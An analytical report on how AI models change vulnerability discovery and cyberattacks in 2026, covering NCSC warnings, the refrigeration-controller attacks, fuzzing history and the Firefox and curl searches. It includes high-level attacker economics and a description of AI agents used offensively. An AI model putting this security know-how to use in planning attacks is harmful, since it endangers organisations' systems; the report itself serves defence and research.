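For most of 2026, officials saw a large rise in patches without a similar rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the UK's NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. A Linux device that no longer gets updates will keep any of those flaws that affect it.

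Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software designed for authorised security tests, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses. They run it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The most common of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

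The NCSC directly attributes only the speed, persistence and low cost of these attacks to AI. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools did nothing a typical attacker couldn't already do. The agents search exhaustively and learn immediately from failure, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

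The NCSC's three statements are hard to reconcile exactly, because in November it dated the rise to a period in which officials had reported no such increase. Investigators may have needed weeks to recognise that AI was involved. AI-assisted attacks may also have replaced manual ones, so they could have risen sharply while the total barely changed. The NCSC gave no count that would settle this.

The rise began within weeks of GLM-5.3's release in late August, but the timing is weak evidence that the end of the Mythos Preview head start caused it. The NCSC did not name GLM-5.3, and the PaperCut attacker had succeeded with a DeepSeek model. More importantly, searching code for unknown flaws does not remove exposed keys or fix badly configured servers. Many of these attacks would have been possible even if maintainers had used the head start to fix every flaw they learned about.

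### Warm freezers

On the night of 11 October, attackers switched freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets into their defrosting cycle and kept them there. Intermarché's units stayed at 50°C for six hours, and the company threw away all the affected food. Some shops had small fires. Two shops in Alsace reported combined losses of €270,000. Reuters' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) put the number of shops at 350 or more, and gHale's later *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning* (2026) put it as high as 700.

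Danfoss said that most of the affected controllers were either old models without security updates or newer ones with outdated software. *France* (Poireault, 2026) adds that the company had patched three flaws in the newer model in March and August 2025. About a year later, a researcher at the security company Claroty showed that an attacker could combine two of these flaws to disable cooling while displaying false temperatures. Danfoss has not confirmed how the attackers got in. Unpatched flaws are the most likely explanation, and *The Cold Chain on Fire*, by the security company Sekoia, also describes the French systems as unpatched.

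A second wave on the night of 1 November affected more than 100 shops in at least seven countries, according to Kovacs's *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return* (2026). Many of the victims were small. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) mentions a butcher near Antwerp who lost meat worth an estimated €15,000, and at least 17 Dutch businesses, including butchers and neighbourhood shops. The same night, someone reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of the French blood service to heat to 110°C, but staff intervened.

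There is no good evidence that these attackers used AI. CERT-FR's French government alert, *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026), names no attacker and does not mention AI, and neither does gHale's account of the American warning that followed. The attackers also did not need AI. The flaws in the newer controller model were public and the controllers were easy to find, so a person with an ordinary script could have changed the settings in many shops at once. Attributing these attacks to capable open AI models would exaggerate the effect those models have had so far.

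### Did a shortage of skilled attackers protect small organisations?

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that weakly defended organisations used to survive because human attackers were scarce. A skilled criminal could attack only a few targets at a time and chose the valuable ones, so a small hospital or utility could rely on being overlooked. If AI makes attacks cheap, that protection may disappear quickly. CSIS also expects AI to make less skilled attackers more effective, and AI agents to attack targets around the world at the same time.

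A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and brings in v if it succeeds. The attacker also spends k on each successful attack to negotiate a ransom and move the money. An attack is then profitable on average if:

v > c/p + k

By AISI's figures, an attempt on its simulated company network takes a human expert 20 hours, or costs $46 with GLM-5.2. At an assumed $100 an hour, the human attempt costs $2,000. Suppose that either attacker succeeds one time in ten. (This is generous to GLM-5.2, which got through only about a third of the network on average.)

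| Cost of collecting the money (k) | Smallest profitable target, human attacker | Smallest profitable target, AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 | $460 |
| $5,000 | $25,000 | $5,460 |

AI makes it worthwhile to attack targets about 43 times smaller than before if collecting the money costs nothing, but less than five times smaller if it costs $5,000 per victim. The cost of collecting may therefore still deter criminals from attacking the smallest organisations, at least until they automate that work too. It won't deter someone who only wants to cause damage. Two days after the French refrigeration attack, no one had demanded a ransom.

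History supports only part of the argument, because small organisations were never safe from attacks that work the same way everywhere. WannaCry infected hundreds of family doctors' practices in 2017 because the worm spread indiscriminately. Each extra machine cost the attackers almost nothing to infect, so even a $300 ransom was worth demanding. The November refrigeration attacks reached butchers because their shops used the same kind of equipment as supermarket chains.

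Small organisations were protected against attacks in which someone had to adapt to each network, and AI agents can now do some of that work. The PaperCut campaign, which had many victims in education, is the best evidence of this. The NCSC's remark about forgotten keys also supports it, but the agency reported incidents "across multiple sectors" without giving their size. A proper test would compare the share of small organisations among the victims of such attacks before and after the summer of 2026. Until someone publishes that comparison, the argument is plausible but has only one well-documented case to support it.

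### Protecting a machine without a patch

The quickest protection is to disconnect the machine from the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found 1,825 Danfoss control panels exposed in France on 11 October and 537 three days later. The numbers of patched and unpatched panels both fell by about 70 percent, so owners were taking the panels offline rather than patching them. Censys thought this was probably the best choice.

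In other countries, which suffered most of the second wave, the number of exposed panels fell by only 17 percent, from 1,166 to 966. This suggests that disconnecting the panels worked in France, although the attackers may have wanted new targets anyway, and some of the November attacks involved controllers from another manufacturer, Copeland. Most owners outside France left their panels exposed despite three weeks' notice of an attack on their type of equipment, which shows that a warning does little for people who don't think it applies to them.

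Disconnecting a controller from the internet also protects it against flaws that nobody has fixed yet. On 2 December, *Danfoss Working on Refrigeration System Fix* (gHale, 2026) reported a further flaw in the newer controllers that Danfoss was still preparing to patch. A controller with every update installed would still have been vulnerable, but an attacker on the internet could not have reached one that was offline.

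Many owners need remote access, however, because one engineer looks after equipment in dozens of shops. For them, CERT-FR suggests filtering as a temporary measure, so that the controller accepts connections only from trusted addresses. Filtering is weaker than disconnection because an attacker who takes over the engineer's computer, or another machine inside the shop's network, can still reach the controller.

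Owners can also limit the damage from a successful attack. The American agencies recommend keeping reliable backups, monitoring, and reviewing the temperature range that a controller will accept. In Ireland, monitoring systems raised the alarm at 13 SuperValu shops, which took the food off sale and stayed open. An alarm needs its own thermometer to be dependable, because the controller itself gave false readings in Claroty's demonstration.

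None of this repairs the flaw, so the lasting solution is to replace the machine. In February 2026, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to list their unsupported edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, and to remove them within 12 to 18 months. These devices are a sensible place to start, since Ee and Kraprayoon cite Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in such equipment. But the order does not cover hospitals, shops or local utilities, and it gives agencies far longer than the 140 days that Anthropic's head start lasted. A head start of that length leaves enough time to disconnect or filter old machines, as French shops did in three days, but rarely enough to replace them.

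Legislation may leave fewer systems unpatched in future. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require makers of connected products to provide security updates for at least five years. The law would not have helped the shops whose controllers Danfoss had retired in 2016. For hospitals, a US government research agency is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws automatically, and one team is building simulated hospitals to test them. Such tools could help with equipment that staff are afraid to update, but only if the manufacturer still exists and is willing to support the change.

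## Did early use of fuzzing tools protect the software that was tested?

Patching protects a machine only against flaws that someone has already found, so whether a head start lasts depends on how many flaws defenders leave for attackers to find later. AI models have not been searching code long enough to show how many they miss, but fuzzing, an older automated way of finding flaws, has a record of more than 30 years. Fuzzing probably protected software well against attackers who used the same tools, but much less well against attackers with better tools and in code that nobody had tested.

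### Who had fuzzing first?

Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, ran the first fuzzing experiments in 1988, feeding random characters to Unix programs and recording which ones crashed or hung. Miller, Fredriksen and So reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that they crashed 25 to 33 percent of the programs on every version of Unix they tested. Many of the crashes came from programs reading or writing past the end of their own data, a mistake that attackers can sometimes use to take over a machine.

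Nobody got a head start from this tool, because Miller's group published the fuzzer, the test data, the results and suggested fixes together. Software makers made little use of them. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, recall hostile reviews and slow adoption. When the group retested three of the systems in 1995, failure rates had fallen from 24–33 percent to 18–23 percent. But some of the same bugs were still there after the makers had had five years to fix them, according to *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a course chapter on the experiments.

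Microsoft came closer to a real head start. In 2008 its researchers described SAGE, a fuzzer that analyses a program's logic to find inputs that reach new parts of it. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023) recount in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* that SAGE was the last check Microsoft ran on Windows 7 and still found a third of all the bugs discovered. Academic researchers described a similar tool, KLEE, in the same year and made it freely available. But KLEE needed a program's source code, and Microsoft kept the Windows code private, so attackers could not simply run KLEE on Windows. It is hard to say how long Microsoft's lead lasted, because attackers rarely publish their tools. Microsoft's researchers estimated that SAGE had saved the company millions of dollars in security updates, but this does not show how many attacks it prevented.

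Attackers and defenders both got the next important tool in 2013, when Michal Zalewski, an engineer at Google, released AFL for free. AFL starts with a few sample inputs and makes small random changes to them. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input has reached, AFL keeps it and changes it further, which helps it reach code deeper in the program.

Google was already fuzzing its Chrome browser on its own machines when it launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects for free. OSS-Fuzz uses public fuzzers, including AFL, which attackers could also use, but Google gave the projects computing power and some secrecy. By 2020 Google was fuzzing its own software and open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. OSS-Fuzz keeps a bug report private for 90 days, or until 30 days after a fix if that comes sooner.

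This was a large advantage in scale rather than strictly a head start, but it could have a similar effect if attackers lacked the resources to search as thoroughly.

### What OSS-Fuzz found

OSS-Fuzz found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects in its first five months, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). Of these, 264 were potential vulnerabilities, including 17 in the video software FFmpeg. By May 2025, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the latest totals on its project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*. *Raise or Check?* (2026) reports that the service included 1,320 projects by August 2025.

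Fuzzers found bugs in many projects almost immediately. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36 percent of the projects in their first session and in 20 percent in their second. By the 26th session the share had fallen below 5 percent, and it then settled at around 2.2 percent. Nearly all the projects have one session a day, so an average project still has about eight sessions a year that find a bug (0.0219 × 365 ≈ 8).

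Most of the bugs found early on had built up before the projects started using OSS-Fuzz. Keller and colleagues traced 8,114 bugs to the code changes that introduced them, and 47 percent were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz. The number of bugs found fell over time in 95 percent of projects, but in only 52 percent when the researchers left out these older bugs. Fuzzing used up the older bugs, but in about half the projects it kept finding newly introduced ones at a steady or rising rate.

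Two studies give very different figures for how long the bugs had existed. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs and found that OSS-Fuzz detected the typical one five days after it appeared. Keller and colleagues found that the typical bug was repaired 324 days after it was introduced. The figures probably differ mainly because Ding and Le Goues dated each bug from OSS-Fuzz's own records, while Keller and colleagues traced bugs back through the project's whole history. The longer figure is a better guide to how long users were exposed, although it covers fewer than a fifth of the reports. The shorter one shows how quickly regular fuzzing can catch a new bug.

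An earlier study, which was not limited to bugs found by fuzzing, found that the typical vulnerability lasted 438 days. Keller and colleagues conclude that fuzzing has reduced how long bugs last. This is plausible, but their study and the earlier one covered different projects and kinds of bug.

Developers usually responded quickly. In Ding and Le Goues's data, the median time to a confirmed fix was 5.3 days. Like the patching figures for 2026, this median excludes unfixed bugs, which made up 22 percent of the total and had been open for a median of 437 days. Developers fixed 71 percent of all the bugs within 90 days.

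Open-source maintainers did much worse with the bugs Anthropic reported in 2026 than with those from OSS-Fuzz. By November, 12 percent of Anthropic's reports had a known patch. One likely reason for the difference is that projects choose to join OSS-Fuzz and prepare their own code for it. Another is that OSS-Fuzz supplies an input that triggers the bug. Developers left 86 percent of OSS-Fuzz bugs unfixed when that input did not trigger them reliably, compared with 12 percent of the rest.

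### Why each new bug costs more to find

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much more a larger search finds. They ran two public fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. 263 of the programs came from OSS-Fuzz and 25 from a Google test set in which every program has a known vulnerability. Most runs lasted six hours.

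Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling their results, so they did not need thousands of machines. They treated extra machines as a way to try more inputs per minute. For example, they assumed that eight machines would find in one hour whatever one machine found in eight. This ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so a real search would benefit less from each extra machine.

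They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs. One machine took almost six hours to make 166 of the OSS-Fuzz runs crash, and 512 machines would take less than a minute.

Finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. Each doubling of the number of machines adds roughly the same number of bugs, so each extra bug requires more new machines than the last.

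The reason is that some bugs are much rarer than others. If a random input has a probability p of triggering a particular bug, the chance that n inputs will find it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

This chance is close to zero when n is much smaller than 1/p, and close to one when n is much larger. Suppose the easiest bug to find turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in two million, the next once in four million, and so on. Doubling the number of inputs then lets testers find roughly one more bug, while the bugs they could already find turn up twice as fast.

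Böhme and Falk note that the computing power needed to find more bugs would not grow exponentially if every bug were equally hard to find. Their evidence on vulnerabilities is limited to the 25 programs in the Google test set. For the other programs, they counted crashes or newly reached code, which mostly followed the same pattern.

Progress was sometimes uneven. The fuzzer began to reach new code faster partway through a 90-day test of libxml2, a library that reads structured documents. Ding and Le Goues likewise found that long quiet periods in OSS-Fuzz alternated with bursts of discoveries. A fuzzer that has stopped finding bugs may therefore be stuck, with many bugs still to find.

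### What a second searcher can find

Suppose each further bug doubles the number of machines needed, and a defender has searched a program with 1,000 machines. An attacker who wants to find five more bugs than the defender in the same time needs 32,000 machines (1,000 × 2^5). To find ten more, the attacker needs about a million. Finding the same bugs as the defender takes only 1,000 machines, or 100 machines running for ten times as long.

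A thorough first search therefore leaves little for a follower with the same tool, provided that developers fix what it finds. It does leave something, because fuzzing is random and the attacker will try different inputs. If the attacker also uses 1,000 machines, the two searches together amount to one search with 2,000, which finds about one bug more than the defender found alone. In general, if the defender uses D machines and the attacker uses A machines for the same time, the average number of bugs that only the attacker finds is:

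log₂(1 + A/D)

| Attacker's machines (defender had 1,000) | Average number of bugs the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 32,000 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 |

An attacker may need only one bug, so even the second row would worry a defender. But most bugs fuzzers find are of limited use to an attacker. In Ding and Le Goues's data, about half mainly made a program crash or run out of resources. Only 2 percent let someone write past the end of a block of memory, one of the most dangerous kinds of bug.

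Böhme and Falk's own example is more favourable to defenders, perhaps too favourable. They imagine that Google increases its 25,000 machines a hundredfold and finds five more critical bugs. They suggest that once Google has fixed these, an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding another. But if a hundredfold increase yields five bugs, each doubling should yield about 0.75 on average (5 / log₂ 100 ≈ 0.75). At that rate, the attacker would more likely than not find at least one.

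Böhme and Falk's experiments also suggest that OSS-Fuzz had already found much of what its fuzzers could easily find. When they started LibFuzzer with the projects' sample inputs, it often stopped reaching new code almost immediately, so they had to remove those inputs to leave it something to discover.

Because repeating a search takes only linear effort, an attacker can also easily find bugs that defenders have found but not fixed. The bugs that turn up most often are the easiest to find again. OSS-Fuzz labels some of these "fuzz blockers", because they keep stopping the program before the fuzzer can test the code beyond them. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix fuzz blockers, compared with 4 days for other bugs, although an attacker would probably find the fuzz blockers first.

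OSS-Fuzz publishes its reports on unfixed bugs after 90 days, so an attacker may no longer need to search for them. The deadline encourages developers to work quickly, but 22 percent of bugs remained unfixed and were public. Many of these were minor or hard to reproduce, which made the risk smaller than that share suggests.

### Where the protection ends

Böhme and Falk's results apply to one fuzzer on one version of a program. A better tool has a different curve, because it changes how hard each bug is to find. Suppose a bug appears only when an input begins with four particular bytes. Random guessing would need about 4.3 billion attempts on average (256^4). A fuzzer that detects each correct byte would need only about 1,000 (4 × 256), and a tool that analyzes the code could produce all four on its first attempt. A defender who had tried a million random inputs would almost certainly have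 missed this bug, but an attacker with either of the better tools would find it easily.

FFmpeg is an example of this limit. In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it. The flaw was already several years old when OSS-Fuzz began testing FFmpeg, no later than May 2017, and it remained through about nine more years of fuzzing. Automated tools had often run the faulty line, but evidently not under the conditions that reveal the mistake. Google said in remarks quoted by The Hacker News (2024) that running every line of a function does not guarantee that the function is free of bugs.

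Other old flaws survived because fuzzers never reached them. Before a fuzzer can test part of a program, someone has to write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes inputs to that part. In 2024 Google reported a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. A language model had written the fuzz target that exposed it. Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found the flaw.

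Finding this flaw required only a new fuzz target, not a better fuzzer, and a person could in principle have written that target. AI made it practical to write many more targets. The new ones reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, or about 1,360 lines per project. SC Media reports that they exposed 26 bugs. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists another OpenSSL flaw, 25 years old, that the bug-finding project found when it repaired faulty fuzz targets.

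Fuzzers also miss whole types of flaw. A program that shows one customer's records to another does not crash, so an ordinary fuzzer will not detect the flaw. Keller and colleagues compared the bugs OSS-Fuzz found with the published vulnerabilities of the same projects, and only 9.2 percent of the bugs were of a type that appeared among those vulnerabilities. Even if a fuzzer had found every bug it could, attackers would still have had other flaws to exploit.

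These old flaws are few compared with the 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz helped to fix, so they do not show that fuzzing failed. But they are only the ones found so far, and their number does not establish how many remain for later AI models to find.

New code also weakens the protection, even if attackers' tools never improve. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found. Fuzz targets can also fail to keep up with new code. In Mbed TLS, another encryption library, the code kept growing while the number of lines the fuzzer reached stayed almost constant, so the tested share of the library steadily shrank.

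Miller's group repeated its original experiment in 2020, using an updated version of its simple fuzzer without modern improvements. It made 12 percent of the tested programs fail on Linux, up from 9 percent in 1995, and 16 percent on macOS, up from 7 percent in 2006. Some of the programs were different, so the increases may not mean the systems had become less reliable. But a method that had been public for 30 years still found bugs in programs that came with widely used systems. Developers had introduced some of these as recently as 2019. Others had been there for years, and Miller and colleagues conclude that regular use of even this basic method could have caught them much earlier.

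## When AI has searched a program once, do later models still find flaws in it?

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in February 2026, and by April a later model, Mythos Preview, had found 271 more. Mythos Preview at first found only one in curl, a much smaller program that several AI tools had already checked. Two decades before AI models could search for flaws, security researchers were already arguing about whether a program can run out of them.

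### Few flaws or many?

Suppose that all of a program's flaws are equally hard to find, and that defenders fix 100 of them. If the program had 120 flaws, 20 remain, and an attacker will need six times as long on average to find one. If it had 1,000, the attacker will need only 11 percent longer. The protection these repairs give therefore depends on the total number of flaws, which nobody can observe.

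Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, sees no reason to doubt that the supply of undiscovered flaws is essentially unlimited in practice. This contradicts the security writer Dan Geer, who believes that flaws are scarce enough for a single buyer to corner the market in them. Spring argues from the theory of computation. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, including whether they can break a security rule. Spring therefore favours fast patching and resilient systems over trying to find the remaining flaws.

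The theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't settle how many flaws a particular program has. A program could have only three, even if no general method could confirm that there isn't a fourth. Spring makes a better argument from the definition of a vulnerability, which is anything that lets someone violate the owner's security policy. Policies change, and they differ between owners. For example, some of the servers that look up internet addresses are meant to answer anyone, while for others answering a stranger is a flaw. A new use for a program can therefore create vulnerabilities without any change to its code.

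Mozilla took the opposite view after its first results with Mythos Preview. Its *The zero-days are numbered* declares that "the defects are finite" and that developers can now hope to find them all. Mozilla doubts that future models will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model had found so far. But a finite number of defects can still be very large, and two weeks later Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) acknowledged that the team had not yet found them all.

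### What the records of old flaws show

If searching uses up a program's flaws, people should find fewer as the program ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this decline in a US government index of vulnerabilities, using data up to May 2003. The study followed four programs from their release: Windows NT 4.0 (111 flaws), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). None showed a clear decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in any program, from 1997 to 2000. The rate of discovery clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

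When Rescorla combined all 1,391 flaws he could date, the rate of discovery did fall over time, which implied that people would find half of the flaws in just under three years (48.6 months × ln 2 ≈ 34 months). This overstates the decline, because programs released during the study were too new to have old flaws. Rescorla concluded that the rate might well be constant, in which case publishing and fixing flaws could cause more attacks than it prevented.

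But with so few flaws per program, Rescorla could easily have missed a slow decline. Ozment and Schechter used better data in *Milk or Wine*. They used OpenBSD's source code history to find when each of 140 flaws had entered the code. The version released in May 1998 already contained 87 of them. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the next seven and a half years to 28 in the second half.

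Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the intervals between reports and estimated that people had found 68 percent of the old flaws, which would leave about 40 (87 / 0.676 − 87 ≈ 42). Progress was slow, since finding half of the reported old flaws took at least 2.6 years. Ozment had earlier estimated a faster decline from a smaller dataset in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because its developers have long put security first.

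In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. The density of known flaws remaining in the code generally fell in both programs, but new code did not become reliably safer. The median flaw lasted 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. One in ten lasted more than 7.3 years in OpenBSD and 4.2 in Firefox.

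These studies can only count flaws that somebody eventually found. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD dates from about 1999, so it was in the code for nearly all of the period that both OpenBSD studies cover. Mozilla found a 20-year-old flaw in the Firefox code that transforms XML documents. It was present in every version that Shi and colleagues examined, but they could not count it. A fall in reports may mean that few flaws remain, or only that people have found most of the flaws that their current methods can find.

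A low number of known vulnerabilities may also simply reflect a lack of effort to find them, as *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, let attackers read the memory of servers that used the encryption library OpenSSL. After its discovery, developers tripled their monthly changes to the library, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, similarly found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. None of the studies of OpenBSD or Firefox could measure how hard people had searched.

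### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

If people find flaws in random order, the size of the supply also determines how often they rediscover them. Rescorla reasons that the chance of rediscovery is then at most:

flaws that people will ever find / all flaws in the program

If a program has an almost unlimited supply of flaws, the chance that an attacker will find the same flaw as a defender is close to zero, so repairing that flaw almost never stops the attacker. Repairs help much more when flaws are few, because rediscovery is then common.

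Estimates from historical data of the chance that someone will find a given flaw within a year vary widely. Rescorla's range from near zero to 22 percent in the most favourable case (1 − e^(−12/48.6) ≈ 0.22), and Ozment and Schechter's estimate for OpenBSD averages about 14 percent. The estimates differ mainly because each depends on an assumption about how many flaws remain undiscovered. They also cover discovery by anyone, so the chance that an attacker finds the flaw first is lower.

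The assumption that people find bugs in random order is also doubtful. When Rescorla defended the paper on a mailing list, the security specialist Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that it was an open question how often people independently rediscover bugs.

The measured rate of rediscovery will be far higher among flaws that people have already found than among all the flaws that exist. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws, each with a 50 percent chance of being found in a search, and 980 hard ones, each with a 0.1 percent chance. One search will find about 11 flaws on average, so it has about a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw picked at random from the program. A second, independent search will find about five of those 11 flaws, or about 46 percent.

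The higher rate is the relevant one for a head start because defenders can repair only the flaws they find. In this example, the program would still have almost all its flaws after the repairs, but an attacker using the same method would find about half as many as before. A program can therefore have nearly unlimited flaws in Spring's sense even when a particular searcher can find few of them.

### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

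The first AI search of Firefox was fairly small. Anthropic began with the part that runs JavaScript, because it is easy to study separately and handles untrusted code, then moved to other parts of the browser. Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. According to Anthropic, by the time its researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that the search lasted two weeks and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Those 14 equal nearly a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. InfoQ (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 also found 90 other bugs, and that some of its findings matched those of traditional methods.

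Mozilla then built its own system for searching with AI. The system assigns a model to a particular file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and track each repair. Mozilla first ran it with Opus 4.6, and switched to an early version of Mythos Preview when it got access. The number of security bugs it fixed per month rose from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April. Mozilla explains where the April bugs came from:

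| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mythos Preview therefore found about eight times as many of these bugs as the other models in the same system. But Mozilla does not say how long it ran each model, and the older models had already had a chance to find the easier bugs.

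Comparing 22 with 271 exaggerates the difference between the models even more. Anthropic ran the first search in two weeks and began with one part of the browser. Mozilla had spent weeks improving the system it used for the second. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques for using them. It also had many more people working on the problem, and over 100 contributed code to the fixes.

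About two thirds of the flaws were of high severity in both searches (14 of 22 and 180 of 271), so severity does not explain the difference. New code cannot be the whole explanation either, because some of the flaws Mozilla found were 15 or 20 years old. Mozilla also found a flaw in code that people inside and outside the organisation had fuzzed extensively, though it does not give the flaw's age.

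Other companies' results have the same problem. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so spending on searches had probably risen sharply too. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. If older models could have found many of the same flaws with more effort, attackers could have used them to do so without waiting for an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

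### What people found in Firefox later

Firefox still had serious flaws in the summer. In July, Firefox 153 fixed flaws, found by people outside Mozilla, that allowed escapes from the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the browser runs web pages (Mozilla, 2026). On 18 August, Mozilla (2026) published a list of flaws fixed in Firefox 154, with 58 entries, 19 of them high severity. Five entries, four of them high severity, credit Amy Burnett of OpenAI. The list doesn't name the tools anyone used, so it's unclear whether a newer model found these five.

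The figures of 271 and 58 do not show that the number of flaws fell, because Mozilla lists outsiders' discoveries individually but combines many of its own into single entries. In April, three entries covered 316 bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview. The August list has four such combined entries and does not give the number of bugs in each.

Outside reports are easier to compare. At least 48 of the August entries credit someone other than Mozilla's fuzzing team or known Firefox staff, compared with 41 outside reports in all of April's releases. Outsiders evidently still had flaws to find in August, though many of them probably had better AI tools by then.

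The August list also shows that the April search missed some old flaws. Three of the combined entries cover bugs that were also in older versions of Firefox that Mozilla still maintains. One of these entries includes version 115, which came out long before the version with the Mythos Preview repairs. Those bugs were almost certainly in the code throughout the April search. Mozilla was directing its AI to selected files at the time, so the model may never have examined the code that contained them.

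The evidence from other programs is similar but less complete. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices during tests by the security company Irregular. In November, OpenAI's system found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, although the Linux Foundation had been one of Anthropic's original partners. It is unclear in both cases how thoroughly anyone had searched the same code with Mythos Preview.

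### curl: one flaw after many searches

Curl is a more encouraging case for defenders. It is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. In its first search, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities. One was real but minor, and the other four were false alarms. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find.

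That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The search may have been less thorough than Mozilla's, or curl may have had few flaws to begin with. Anthropic also sent more reports later, and some of the 15 that the maintainer had not rejected by November may describe real flaws the first search missed.

The difference in size between curl and Firefox may matter most. A small team can search a compact program like curl repeatedly, with one tool after another. Firefox has far more code and many interacting parts, and a flaw may appear only when several of those parts behave unusually at once. One search with a good model is therefore much less likely to be enough for Firefox.

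### When attackers use similar models

Two people who run the same AI model on the same program, with similar instructions, will probably find more of the same flaws than two human experts would, because experts differ in what they know and where they look. This overlap makes each repair more valuable, because it is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have found. It also makes an unrepaired flaw more dangerous, even if only its finder and the maintainer know about it.

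There is little direct evidence on how much different models' findings overlap. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified code patterns matching four of six security flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a program that helps devices on small networks look up internet addresses. This suggests an overlap of two thirds, but with only six flaws, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25 percent to over 90 percent. It is also unclear whether the people who reported the six flaws used AI.

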